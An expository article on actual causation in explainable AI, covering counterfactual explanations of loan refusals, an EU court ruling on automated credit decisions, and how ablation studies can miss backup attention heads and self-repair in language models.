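DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and Saliency trace the output back through the network to the inputs. Shapley values and KernelShap estimate how much each input adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. Averaging can hide an input's effect. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so making one input true raises or lowers the output depending on the other.

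B-ReX had the best scores in both columns, but it had an advantage because the test measures the quantity that B-ReX is designed to estimate, while Shapley values measure something else. B-ReX also did poorly on some formulas. For "exactly one of *A* and *B*, and exactly one of *C* and *D*", its top-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for Saliency and 73 per cent for DeepLift.

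The test also avoids the problem of what to put in place of a hidden input. Its formulas use a logic with three values, true, false and "unassigned", and B-ReX hides an input by making it unassigned. If *B* is unassigned, "*A* or *B*" is still true when *A* is true, but has no definite value when *A* is false. A pixel has no "unassigned" value, because any colour we could give it might appear in a real picture.

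## A refused loan: explaining decisions when the inputs affect one another

The facts in a loan application affect one another, unlike the pixels of an image file, which we can edit one at a time. An applicant who earned more would probably also save more and spend a smaller share of their income on debt. To explain a refusal, we therefore have to decide what happens to the other facts when one of them changes.

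In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the *counterfactual explanation*, which became a standard way to explain such decisions. It describes the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. The three researchers wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

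### The nearest successful application

Wachter and colleagues search for a new application *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the actual application, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the new one, and *y*′ is the output the applicant wanted. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. The distance *d* adds up the changes to the features:

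*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values of feature *k* and the median. If it is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for savings, then earning £5,000 more and saving £2,000 more both count as changes of 0.5.

Lewis imagined the closest world without the cause and asked whether the effect would still occur. Wachter and colleagues start from the outcome instead, by supposing that the bank grants the loan and looking at how the nearest approved application differs from the real one. Their measure of distance between applications also ignores the laws of nature, which mattered most in Lewis's comparison of worlds. It counts an application with a higher income and the same savings as near, even if a higher income would change anyone's savings.

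An explanation based on the nearest successful application can leave out a cause. Suppose a bank requires 100 points, and an applicant has 95 after losing 10 for living in a certain postcode. Either an extra £1,000 of income, worth 5 points, or a different postcode would have secured the loan. The applicant's income and postcode are therefore both but-for causes of the refusal, yet the applicant hears only about the income and has no reason to suspect the postcode, which may be the better ground for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues suggested telling people about several different changes that would reverse the decision, which makes such an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

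The nearest successful application can also differ from the real one in something that did not cause the refusal. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and is refused. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because the bank rejects men with bad credit. Changing only her credit would not have helped either, because the bank would not have checked it. The nearest application that succeeds therefore changes both, so a counterfactual explanation would mention her credit even though the bank never checked it.

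Under the 2015 definition, we can hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed a check would have got the loan, so her gender is a cause by itself and her credit is not part of any cause. As with Suzy's throw, this answer relies on a situation that the rules exclude, in which the bank checks a man with bad credit and he does not fail.

### Income and the share that goes on debt

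Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant's income is below £40,000 a year or if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. An applicant earns £30,000 a year and pays £15,000 towards debts, which is 50 per cent of income, so the bank has two grounds for refusal.

| | Income | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 30 | 50% | Refuse |
| Raise income, keep the ratio | **45** | **50%** | Refuse |
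| Lower the ratio, keep income | 30 | **33%** | Refuse |
| Change both | **45** | **33%** | Grant |
| Raise income, recompute the ratio | **45** | 15/45 = 33% | Grant |

If we treat income and the ratio as independent inputs, we can use only the first four rows. Neither change alone reverses the refusal, so under the 2015 definition the two facts are a cause only together, like the lightning and the match in the dry forest.

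But the bank computes the ratio from income. If the applicant earned 45 and still paid 15, the ratio would fall to 33 per cent and the bank would grant the loan. Income is therefore a but-for cause. The ratio is not part of any cause, because every change that would reverse the refusal has to raise income, and raising income is enough by itself.

The two models also lead to different advice. With independent inputs, the nearest successful application has an income of 40 and a ratio of 40 per cent, so the applicant may conclude that she has to both earn more and pay off debts. But an income of 40 would have been enough on its own, because her payments of 15 would then have been 37.5 per cent of it.

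The result also depends on the alternatives we consider. If the applicant paid 20 towards debts, an income of 45 would leave the ratio at 44 per cent, and she would need to earn 50 to bring it down to 40 per cent. Someone who considered only incomes up to 45 would have to conclude that her income was not a cause by itself.

Whether the ratio is a cause also depends on the definition. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, it is a cause even when the bank computes it from income, because we can suppose that income is 45 while setting the ratio ourselves. The bank then refuses the loan at 50 per cent and grants it at 33. An applicant with an income of 45 and payments of 15 cannot have a ratio of 50 per cent, but the definitions allow a contingency to break equations.

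Each way of treating the ratio answers a sensible question. An auditor who changes the ratio in the application file and leaves the income alone learns how the bank's rule handles those two numbers. The applicant can't make that change. She wants to know what would have happened if she had earned more, and answering that requires the equation for the ratio.

### Advice that an applicant can act on

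Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, draws a similar line between explaining how a program behaves and guiding someone's actions. For the second purpose, we need a causal model of the part of the world that the program makes predictions about. In his example, a bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and an applicant's savings are 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings above 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a program trained on past cases might treat the box as a reliable sign. It would be absurd to advise someone to rent a box in order to get a loan.

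Savings of 45,001 are *directly sufficient* for the loan, because they guarantee it whatever values the other variables take. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are only *weakly sufficient*, because they lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000 only if nobody changes the other variables. An applicant told that her income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of her savings, which would reduce the total to 150,000, and the bank would refuse the loan.

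Beckers's remedy is to say which variables must be left alone. Let *N* be a set of variables that includes the outcome, and let *C* be all the variables outside *N* and *X*. Then *X* = *x* is *strongly sufficient* for the outcome along *N* if, for some values *n* that include the outcome,

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *C* ← *c*](*N* = *n*), for every context *u* and all values *c*

The income and deposit are strongly sufficient along the set that contains the savings and the loan, which means they guarantee the loan as long as she doesn't touch her savings. Beckers calls the facts together with the protected variables a sufficient explanation. A true sufficient explanation is good if we can't get another by dropping some of the facts or some of the protected variables.

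A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, gives a change that would have altered the outcome. Beckers places actual causes between sufficient explanations and counterfactual ones. Roughly, an actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation and has some alternative value that would not have made the explanation better. This requires more than sufficiency, because we have to compare the actual value with an alternative, but the alternative need not reverse the outcome.

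By that standard, the ratio of 50 per cent seems to be a cause of the refusal after all, because it guarantees a refusal at any income, while a ratio of 33 per cent does not. Beckers and Halpern would agree on what the bank would have done in every row of the table above. They differ on whether a fact that was enough for the refusal is a cause even if changing it alone would not have changed the decision. An applicant should hear about the ratio if she asks on what grounds the bank refused, but she needs to hear only about income if she asks what she could have changed.

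### Scores for single features

In 2021 Mothilal and colleagues scored each feature in two ways by searching for changes that reverse the decision. A feature has high *necessity* if a program can often reverse the decision by changing that feature alone. It has high *sufficiency* if the program rarely finds a way to reverse the decision with that feature fixed. If the program treats the inputs as independent, our applicant's income and ratio both have no necessity and the highest possible sufficiency. If it recomputes the ratio, income gains necessity but the ratio does not.

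Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, on three datasets, two on lending and one on adults' incomes. The features that the tools ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's decision. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that changing the feature would have reversed the decision.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives each feature value a single score, the degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern defined. In an example with four yes-or-no features, one value scores 1 because changing it alone changes the classifier's label. Another scores 1/3 because changing it affects the label only if two other values are changed too.

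With independent inputs, our applicant's income and ratio each score 1/2. If the bank computes the ratio from income, income scores 1, and the ratio scores 0 under the 2015 definition but still 1/2 under the older ones. A published score therefore means little unless we know which definition and equations produced it.

Whoever calculates these scores can exempt features that shouldn't be varied, such as a feature whose value couldn't have been different. An exempt feature can't be a cause or belong to a contingency, so exempting it may change other features' scores. Calculating the scores is intractable in general, even for yes-or-no features.

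Bertossi also connects causes with consistency-based diagnosis, an older way of finding faults in machines. An engineer assumes that every part of a circuit works, finds that this contradicts the observed output, and looks for a minimal set of parts whose failure would remove the contradiction. A part belongs to such a set exactly when its working is an actual cause of the contradiction, and the other members of the set are its contingency. We can analyze a refusal in the same way, by assuming that the bank should have granted the loan and finding which facts in the application conflict with that assumption.

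### Finding the causes

The constructed example has two inputs, but real applications have many more. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) offer approximate methods that also work for models that involve chance or have variables with more than two values. The simplest method starts by changing single variables and checking whether the outcome disappears. It keeps the most promising changes, using a rule of thumb that the user supplies, and extends each by changing another variable or holding another at its actual value. Keeping more changes at each step takes longer but finds more of the causes.

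A second method requires knowing which variables depend on which. It searches for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then works back to the variables that affect those. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version finds all the actual causes and no others. For models that involve chance, a third method repeats a test only when its result is still unclear, which reduced the number of runs by up to 37 per cent.

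They tested these methods on a security scenario in which 2, 5 or 10 attackers try to obtain a computer's master key, with 20 situations for each number of attackers. Ten attackers require more than 100 variables, but the exact version of the second method found every cause in 1.23 seconds on average. The simple search often missed most of the causes, and the second method scored up to 90 points higher than it on a 0-to-100 scale of how well the causes found matched the true ones.

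They also ran the second method on 300 small random models after introducing mistakes about which variables affect which. When they added one or two false dependencies for each variable, the method still found every cause, but needed roughly twice as many runs of the model. When they removed up to one true dependency for each variable, it found the correct set of causes in only 40 per cent of the models. Removing up to two reduced this to 14 per cent. A lender who is unsure whether income affects another feature should therefore include the dependency.

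*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, from August 2026, presents an exact method for yes-or-no features. In one example, an applicant has high expenses, unsecured debt and a guarantor, but no high income and no negative cashflow. A network gives the applicant a risk score of at least 0.5, so the bank classes them as high risk. If the features are independent, there are three causes, each a pair of features: income and expenses, income and debt, and expenses and debt. If equations connect the features, the lack of a high income is a cause by itself, and the expenses and debt together are still a cause.

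That result depends largely on an odd equation. High income normally leads to high expenses in this model, but a background factor can reverse the rule. This applicant has high expenses without a high income, so the rule must be reversed for them, and giving them a high income would lower their expenses, which few lenders would expect. The example shows that both connected inputs and a doubtful equation can change which inputs count as causes.

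The method considers single facts before pairs, and pairs before larger sets, and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. For each candidate, it makes the change and leaves the other features undecided between following their equations and keeping their actual values. It then calculates the range of scores the network could give. To do this, it replaces the logic in the equations with arithmetic that gives the same answers for 0 and 1:

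- "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*;
- "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*;
- "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*;
- "exactly one of *a* and *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

The candidate is a cause if the whole range is below 0.5, and no contingency can make it a cause if the whole range is at least 0.5. Otherwise the method settles one undecided feature each way and calculates two new ranges. For the applicant's income, the first range runs from 0.07 to 0.96, so the method has to continue. Once the expenses follow their equation, the score falls below 0.5 whichever way the method treats cashflow, so the income is a cause.

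The tests used random causal models with 6 to 34 features, nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run.

| Method | Every run finished up to | No run finished from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of scores | 28 features | 34 features |
| Exhaustive search | 20 features | 22 features |
| Search by Reyd and colleagues | 12 features | 16 features |
| Integer programming | No size | 10 features |

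With 20 features, the median time was 5.8 seconds for the new method and 92 seconds for the exhaustive search. The search by Reyd and colleagues was the fastest with up to 10 features but slowed sharply beyond that, even though it had handled more than 100 variables in the security scenario. One likely reason for the slowdown is that every feature feeds directly into the network, so working back from the outcome begins with a search through all of them. Of the 115 runs the new method finished, 69 per cent had more than one cause and 18 per cent had none, because no permitted change moved the network's output far enough.

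A case study used records from SNAP, the main food-assistance scheme in the United States. A network trained on 30,639 households predicted whether a review would find a mistake in a household's benefits. Its inputs were 20 yes-or-no features, and federal rules determine ten of them from the other ten, much as our bank computes the ratio from income. The network was right in 62.8 per cent of test cases, barely better than the 60.3 per cent from always giving the more common answer. Its low accuracy doesn't affect whether the causes identified for its outputs are correct, but it does make those outputs a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

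The households the network flagged had only 11 different profiles. The method found a median of 23 causes for each profile, or 50 when it treated the features as independent. For 14.9 per cent of the causes found this second way, the change no longer removed the flag once the method recomputed the dependent features. Even 23 causes are too many for most people to use, and some involve a feature such as "eligible", which a household can't change directly.

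### Scoring causes by sampling

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, from September 2026, replaces the search for causes with a score that a program can estimate by sampling. It applies the score to a version of the Old Boys' Club Bank that involves chance. The bank now checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and still rejects everyone it doesn't check. It grants loans to 5 per cent of the men who fail and refuses 10 per cent of the women who pass.

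To score Alice's gender, the program picks random sets of features. When a set includes gender, it asks whether the bank refuses her with her actual values, and whether it would grant the loan if those features were different. In half the draws, it holds the result of the credit check at its actual value. Sets without gender count as failures. For Alice's gender, the two success rates are 0.667 and 0.394, and the score is their product, 0.263. Bob, a man with bad credit whom the bank checked and refused, provides the comparison:

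| | Score with nothing held fixed | Score with the check's result sometimes held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice's credit | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob's gender | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob's credit | 0.228 | 0.119 |

Gender ranks above credit for Alice only in the last column, so the correct ranking depends on holding the check's result fixed. (The paper's general definition uses the same draw for both questions, which would make Alice's scores in that column 0.394 and 0.298, with the same ranking.)

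The paper defends giving Alice's credit a positive score because the bank might have checked it. But nearly four-fifths of that score comes from cases where the bank did not check her credit, and in those cases changing her credit helps only when the program changes her gender too. The bank's records would show whether it checked Alice's credit. If it did not, a positive score for her credit doesn't describe what happened to her.

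Sampling makes it practical to find causes in larger models. In one test, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling handled between 73 and 145 variables within an hour. It identified causes correctly at least 85 per cent of the time in models with up to 89 variables, according to the paper's introduction, or up to about 60 variables, according to its summary of results. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only under a rare contingency, and in the worst case finding such a cause takes as long as an exact search. The method also needs a complete causal model, including the probabilities, and few lenders have one.

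### Does a reversing change identify a cause at all?

Some critics object that counterfactual explanations were developed without a definition of a cause, so they may report correlation rather than causal dependence. The SNAP results might seem to support this, because the paper calls the 14.9 per cent of causes that failed after recomputation "spurious".

But suppose someone changes a few features, leaves the others as they were, runs the model again and gets a different decision. This meets AC2 of the 2015 definition, even when the features depend on one another, because all the other features are held at their actual values. The set of changed facts may include unnecessary ones, but removing them leaves an actual cause, so every reversing change checked this way contains an actual cause of the model's output.

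This applies to the "spurious" sets too. They failed a stricter test, which required all the dependent features to follow their equations. The main example in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* would also fail that test. In that example, an applicant's negative cashflow counts as an actual cause, although changing the cashflow lowers the risk rating only if we hold another feature fixed. The 14.9 per cent is therefore better evidence of how often advice would fail in practice than of how often an explanation names no cause.

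So the objection is wrong about explanations that someone has checked by running the model, but weaker versions of it are right. A reversing change may contain a cause without showing which of its parts is the cause, as with Alice's gender and credit. It may also leave out other causes, as with the postcode. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether race or age played any part in it, and a single reversing change that doesn't mention them doesn't rule them out.

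The cause is also a cause of the program's output only. If a program has learned to approve anyone with a safety deposit box, having no box may really be why it rejected someone. But in the world Beckers describes, renting a box would not improve the applicant's ability to repay.

### What European law requires

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of this kind in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU's data protection regulation gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

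The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

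The judgment therefore allows counterfactual explanations but leaves open whether other data should stay the same when one item changes. A lender could tell our applicant that an income of 45 would not have changed the result, which is true if the ratio stays at 50 per cent and false if the lender recomputes it. The requirement to explain the procedure actually applied may matter more to someone like Alice. The bank could truthfully tell her that a man with good credit would have got the loan, without revealing that it never looked at her credit.

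## A language model with backup components: causes that removal misses

The bank's customers could ask only which facts in their applications had led to a refusal. Someone who has a model's weights can also ask which parts of the model led to an output. Researchers usually look for those parts by removing one and checking whether the output changes. But language models often compensate for the removal, so this test can miss a part that led to the output.

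Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the stream. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

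### Removing or replacing a component

To ablate a component, a researcher

1. runs the model on a prompt and records the logits;
2. runs it again on the same prompt, but replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over other prompts, or with its output on an unrelated prompt;
3. lets every later component respond to the change;
4. compares the new logits with the old ones.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with one from a prompt that calls for a different answer. In Mueller's example, "The manager" calls for "is" and "The managers" calls for "are". The researcher runs the plural prompt and stores one component's activation, then runs the singular prompt with the stored activation in place of the original. If "are" becomes more likely relative to "is", the component affects which verb the model prefers.

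Both methods apply the but-for test to part of a network. The prompt is the context, the component's activation is the candidate cause *X* = *x*, and the replacement is the alternative *x*′. A component can pass the test with one replacement and fail it with another, because zero may be a value that the component never takes, an average keeps whatever the other prompts have in common, and a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts.

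### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, fills in the missing name after prompts like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

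They found a *circuit* of 26 heads, a set of components that together perform the task. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this information to steer a third group away from John. This third group, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers they knew of to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each one's output with its average on sentences that contained three unrelated names. The gap between the two logits shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over the copying. They selected the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the output and called them *backup name movers*. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

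The circuit includes these backups, and on its own it reproduced 87 per cent of the full model's logit gap. But a complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when researchers remove the same heads from both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the two respond differently, and found some that left their logit gaps as much as 3.09 apart.

### One head and its backup

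Suppose a model gives the right answer if that answer's score is at least 2. Head *A* adds 3 to that score. Backup head *B* adds 2.5 if *A* adds nothing, and otherwise adds nothing.

| | As it happened | Remove *A* | Remove *A* and hold *B* at 0 | Remove *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 3 | **0** | **0** | 3 |
| *B* | 0 | 2.5 | **0** | **0** |
| Score | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

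Removing *A* doesn't change the answer, so *A* is not a but-for cause. But if we remove *A* while holding *B* at its actual value of 0, the answer becomes wrong. *A* is therefore an actual cause under the 2015 definition, and *B* is not, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two effects of changing a component. The *total effect* is the change in the output when all later components respond. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps its original value. Removing *A* has a total effect of −0.5 and a direct effect of −3. Measuring either effect amounts to a but-for test, with nothing held fixed for the total effect and everything else held fixed for the direct effect.

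The 2015 definition also lets us hold only some components fixed, which matters for heads early in a network. Suppose an earlier head does nothing except switch *A* on. If we remove it and let everything respond, *A* stops, *B* takes over and the score is 2.5. If we instead hold everything else fixed, *A* still adds 3, and the answer is right in both cases. But if we remove the head, hold only *B* at 0 and let *A* respond, the score falls to 0. The earlier head is therefore an actual cause, although neither its total effect nor its direct effect changes the answer.

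Now suppose two heads each add 2.5 at the same time, whatever the other does. The score is 5, and removing either head leaves 2.5, which is still enough. Neither head's output is 0, so we can't hold one head at 0 to reveal the other's influence. We have to remove both to change the answer, so only the pair is a cause, and each head is part of it.

This depends on how we define the outcome. If the outcome is that the score was exactly 5, each head is a but-for cause by itself. Researchers usually measure logits, so they would notice both heads. They might overlook *A*, since removing it lowers the score by only 0.5.

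### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole layer of attention heads with its output on other prompts, and measured how much the logit fell for the word the model had ranked highest.

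In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that rely on it. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the preferred word's logit, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports the word is missing. Together, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

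Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason models develop backups. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the layer that normally does a task or the parts that replace it should be considered responsible for the output, and suggested using Halpern's theory of actual causes to decide. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a backup that was inactive in the original run was not a cause of the output, no matter how much it would have contributed in another run.

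In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text. One experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

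Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division increases the effect of everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as rough.

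### Holding real backups fixed

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the test from the table on GPT-2 small. On their prompts, the right name's logit was on average 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the three name movers reduced this lead to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72.

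So the backups hide part of the name movers' effect. This test shows that the name movers caused part of Mary's lead over John, but not that they caused the model to choose Mary, because the right name still led by 1.72 on average. The answer may have changed on some prompts, but we can't identify them from an average.

The evidence from newer models is less detailed. Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of tokens. *Induction heads* continue such a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They removed some of these heads, looked for others that then became more important, and added those to an incomplete circuit. In all eight models, this improved the circuit more than adding random heads did, but it was better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

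*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the effects of removing five strong induction heads with those of removing the larger communities of heads to which they belong. Compensation was strongest in the larger models, where removing the five heads reduced the gain from repetition by only 4.7 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large. Removing a community of 184 heads from GPT-2 large eliminated the gain, but it also badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text, and removing random sets of similar size reduced the gain by over 20 per cent.

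In some newer models, later layers counteract earlier ones even when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, layers in the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

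When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer could instead push in the direction of the removed output, especially early in the network. They caution that removal creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different origin from the ordinary corrections.

### What single removals leave out

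Mueller argues that relying on the but-for test leads interpretability researchers to miss redundant causes and encourages them to assume, wrongly, that dependence is transitive.

Removing one component at a time can miss both simultaneous causes and causes that have backups. Suppose one unit detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and a third predicts the names of countries in response to either. If the third unit's activity levels off once one detector is active, then when both are active, removing either one makes little difference to the third unit. A researcher who tests one unit at a time may conclude that neither detector matters.

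Mueller admits that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because components often add to an effect and so can still be detected one by one. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) provides some evidence of it in models that perform the simple tasks of reversing and sorting sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from removing them separately. But these models are very different from large language models, and the extra damage doesn't show whether the components were simultaneous causes or backups. To distinguish the two, we need to know whether the remaining components changed their outputs when the others were removed.

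The second argument is that one component can affect another, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. Suppose other parts of a model give the right answer a score of 3. One head subtracts 2, and a later head responds by adding 2. The first head caused the second to act, and without the second head the score would have been 1 and the answer wrong. But without the first head, the second would not have acted, and the score would still have been 3. So the first head did not cause the right answer, just as the boulder did not cause the hiker to walk on.

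Halpern gave conditions under which dependence is transitive. For example, if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A as long as B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller thinks single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because each has many inputs and information can flow around it. A whole residual stream could lie on every path, but it contains too much for anyone to interpret easily.

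Mueller illustrates the consequences with Pythia 70M, a small model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had traced this ability to *features*, patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. One feature in layer 3 represented the idea of the next item in a sequence. But it had no inputs in the circuit, because the study looked for features that affected the final prediction, not ones that affected this feature.

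Mueller repeated the search with the layer-3 feature as the outcome. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, features in the next detected lists of numbers, and features in the one after that detected increasing lists. The search also found features for commas in number lists and some that responded to citations.

This is good evidence that looking only at the final output hides how a model builds an intermediate result. It is weaker evidence that dependence is not transitive here, because the early features may affect the final prediction too little for the original search to include them. Mueller also labelled the features by hand.

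### Finding the missing causes

One remedy is to remove several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests a step-by-step search that builds up a set without trying every combination.

Mueller also recommends testing in both directions. Besides removing a component from a run that succeeds, a researcher can restore it in a run that fails. Suppose that on another prompt neither of our heads adds anything to the right answer's score. We can then copy one head's activity from the successful run into this one:

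| | Remove one head from the successful run | Restore one head in the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (each adds 2.5) | Right, so we miss both | Right, so we find both |
| The answer needs both heads (each adds 1.2) | Wrong, so we find both | Wrong, so we miss both |
| *A* has backup *B* | Right, so we miss *A* | Right when we restore *A*, so we find it |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version of the first two rows and combine the two tests to recover both kinds of structure. They found that "either is enough" connections typically link backup paths for the same function. But the combined test still misses *B*, since restoring *B*'s original activity of 0 adds nothing. Leaving out *B* is correct if we want the causes of this answer, but it is a serious omission if we want to stop the model from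 giving such answers, because *B* would still produce them after we removed *A*.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, calculate the difference between the two tests. Removing a component measures its effect while the rest of the model processes the original prompt, and restoring it measures its effect while the rest processes the other prompt. The difference is an *interaction*, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In our example, removing *A* lowers the score by 0.5, while restoring it raises the score by 3. The interaction is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and its size is the amount that *B* makes up when *A* is removed.

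Researchers found the same kind of negative interaction for the backup heads in GPT-2, which makes those heads look unimportant when removed one at a time. Restoring components one at a time instead underrates the heads that detect a repeated name, which score close to zero because they help only when other heads are active too. In GPT-2 medium, the two tests ranked the heads for the name task very differently, with a correlation of 0.15.

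Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then after removing a known set of important heads. They rank the heads by how much this effect grows. When the known set was the three name movers, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

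Gong and colleagues also prove that no method that scores heads one by one in the intact model can always succeed. Until someone removes the head it backs up, a perfectly silent backup looks the same as a head that does nothing. Their method needs only two measurements per head, plus two for the whole model, but a researcher must find the main heads first. Its results also depend on finding the right ones. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the documented backups ranked no better than chance.

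### States the network never reaches

Holding *B* at 0 while removing *A* puts the network in a state it may never reach on its own, since *B* always becomes active when *A* is inactive. A critic could object that the result describes a broken network, not the one that produced the answer.

The objection applies to ordinary ablation too. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation may create activations that no input can produce, and that the model wasn't trained to behave sensibly in those states. For example, when ablation shrinks the residual stream, the remaining components gain extra weight. This can be mistaken for repair, but it is a side effect of arithmetic that the model performs on every prompt.

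We can check for some side effects. Gong and colleagues repeated their search while holding the scaling at its original value. The documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, and the ranking improved, so the scaling had not created these backups. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they also do this in normal use.

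The objection does not make the causal claim false either, because the network's equations determine the result for any activations, including ones that no prompt produces. The bottle example relies on a similar state, in which Billy misses a standing bottle.

But the state we choose can support a claim that few people would expect. Suppose other components give the right answer a score of 2.5, *A* adds 3, and a later neuron subtracts 70 per cent of whatever *A* adds:

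| | As it happened | Remove *A* | Remove *A* and hold the neuron fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other components | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *A* | 3 | **0** | **0** |
| Later neuron | −2.1 | 0 | **−2.1** |
| Score | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong |

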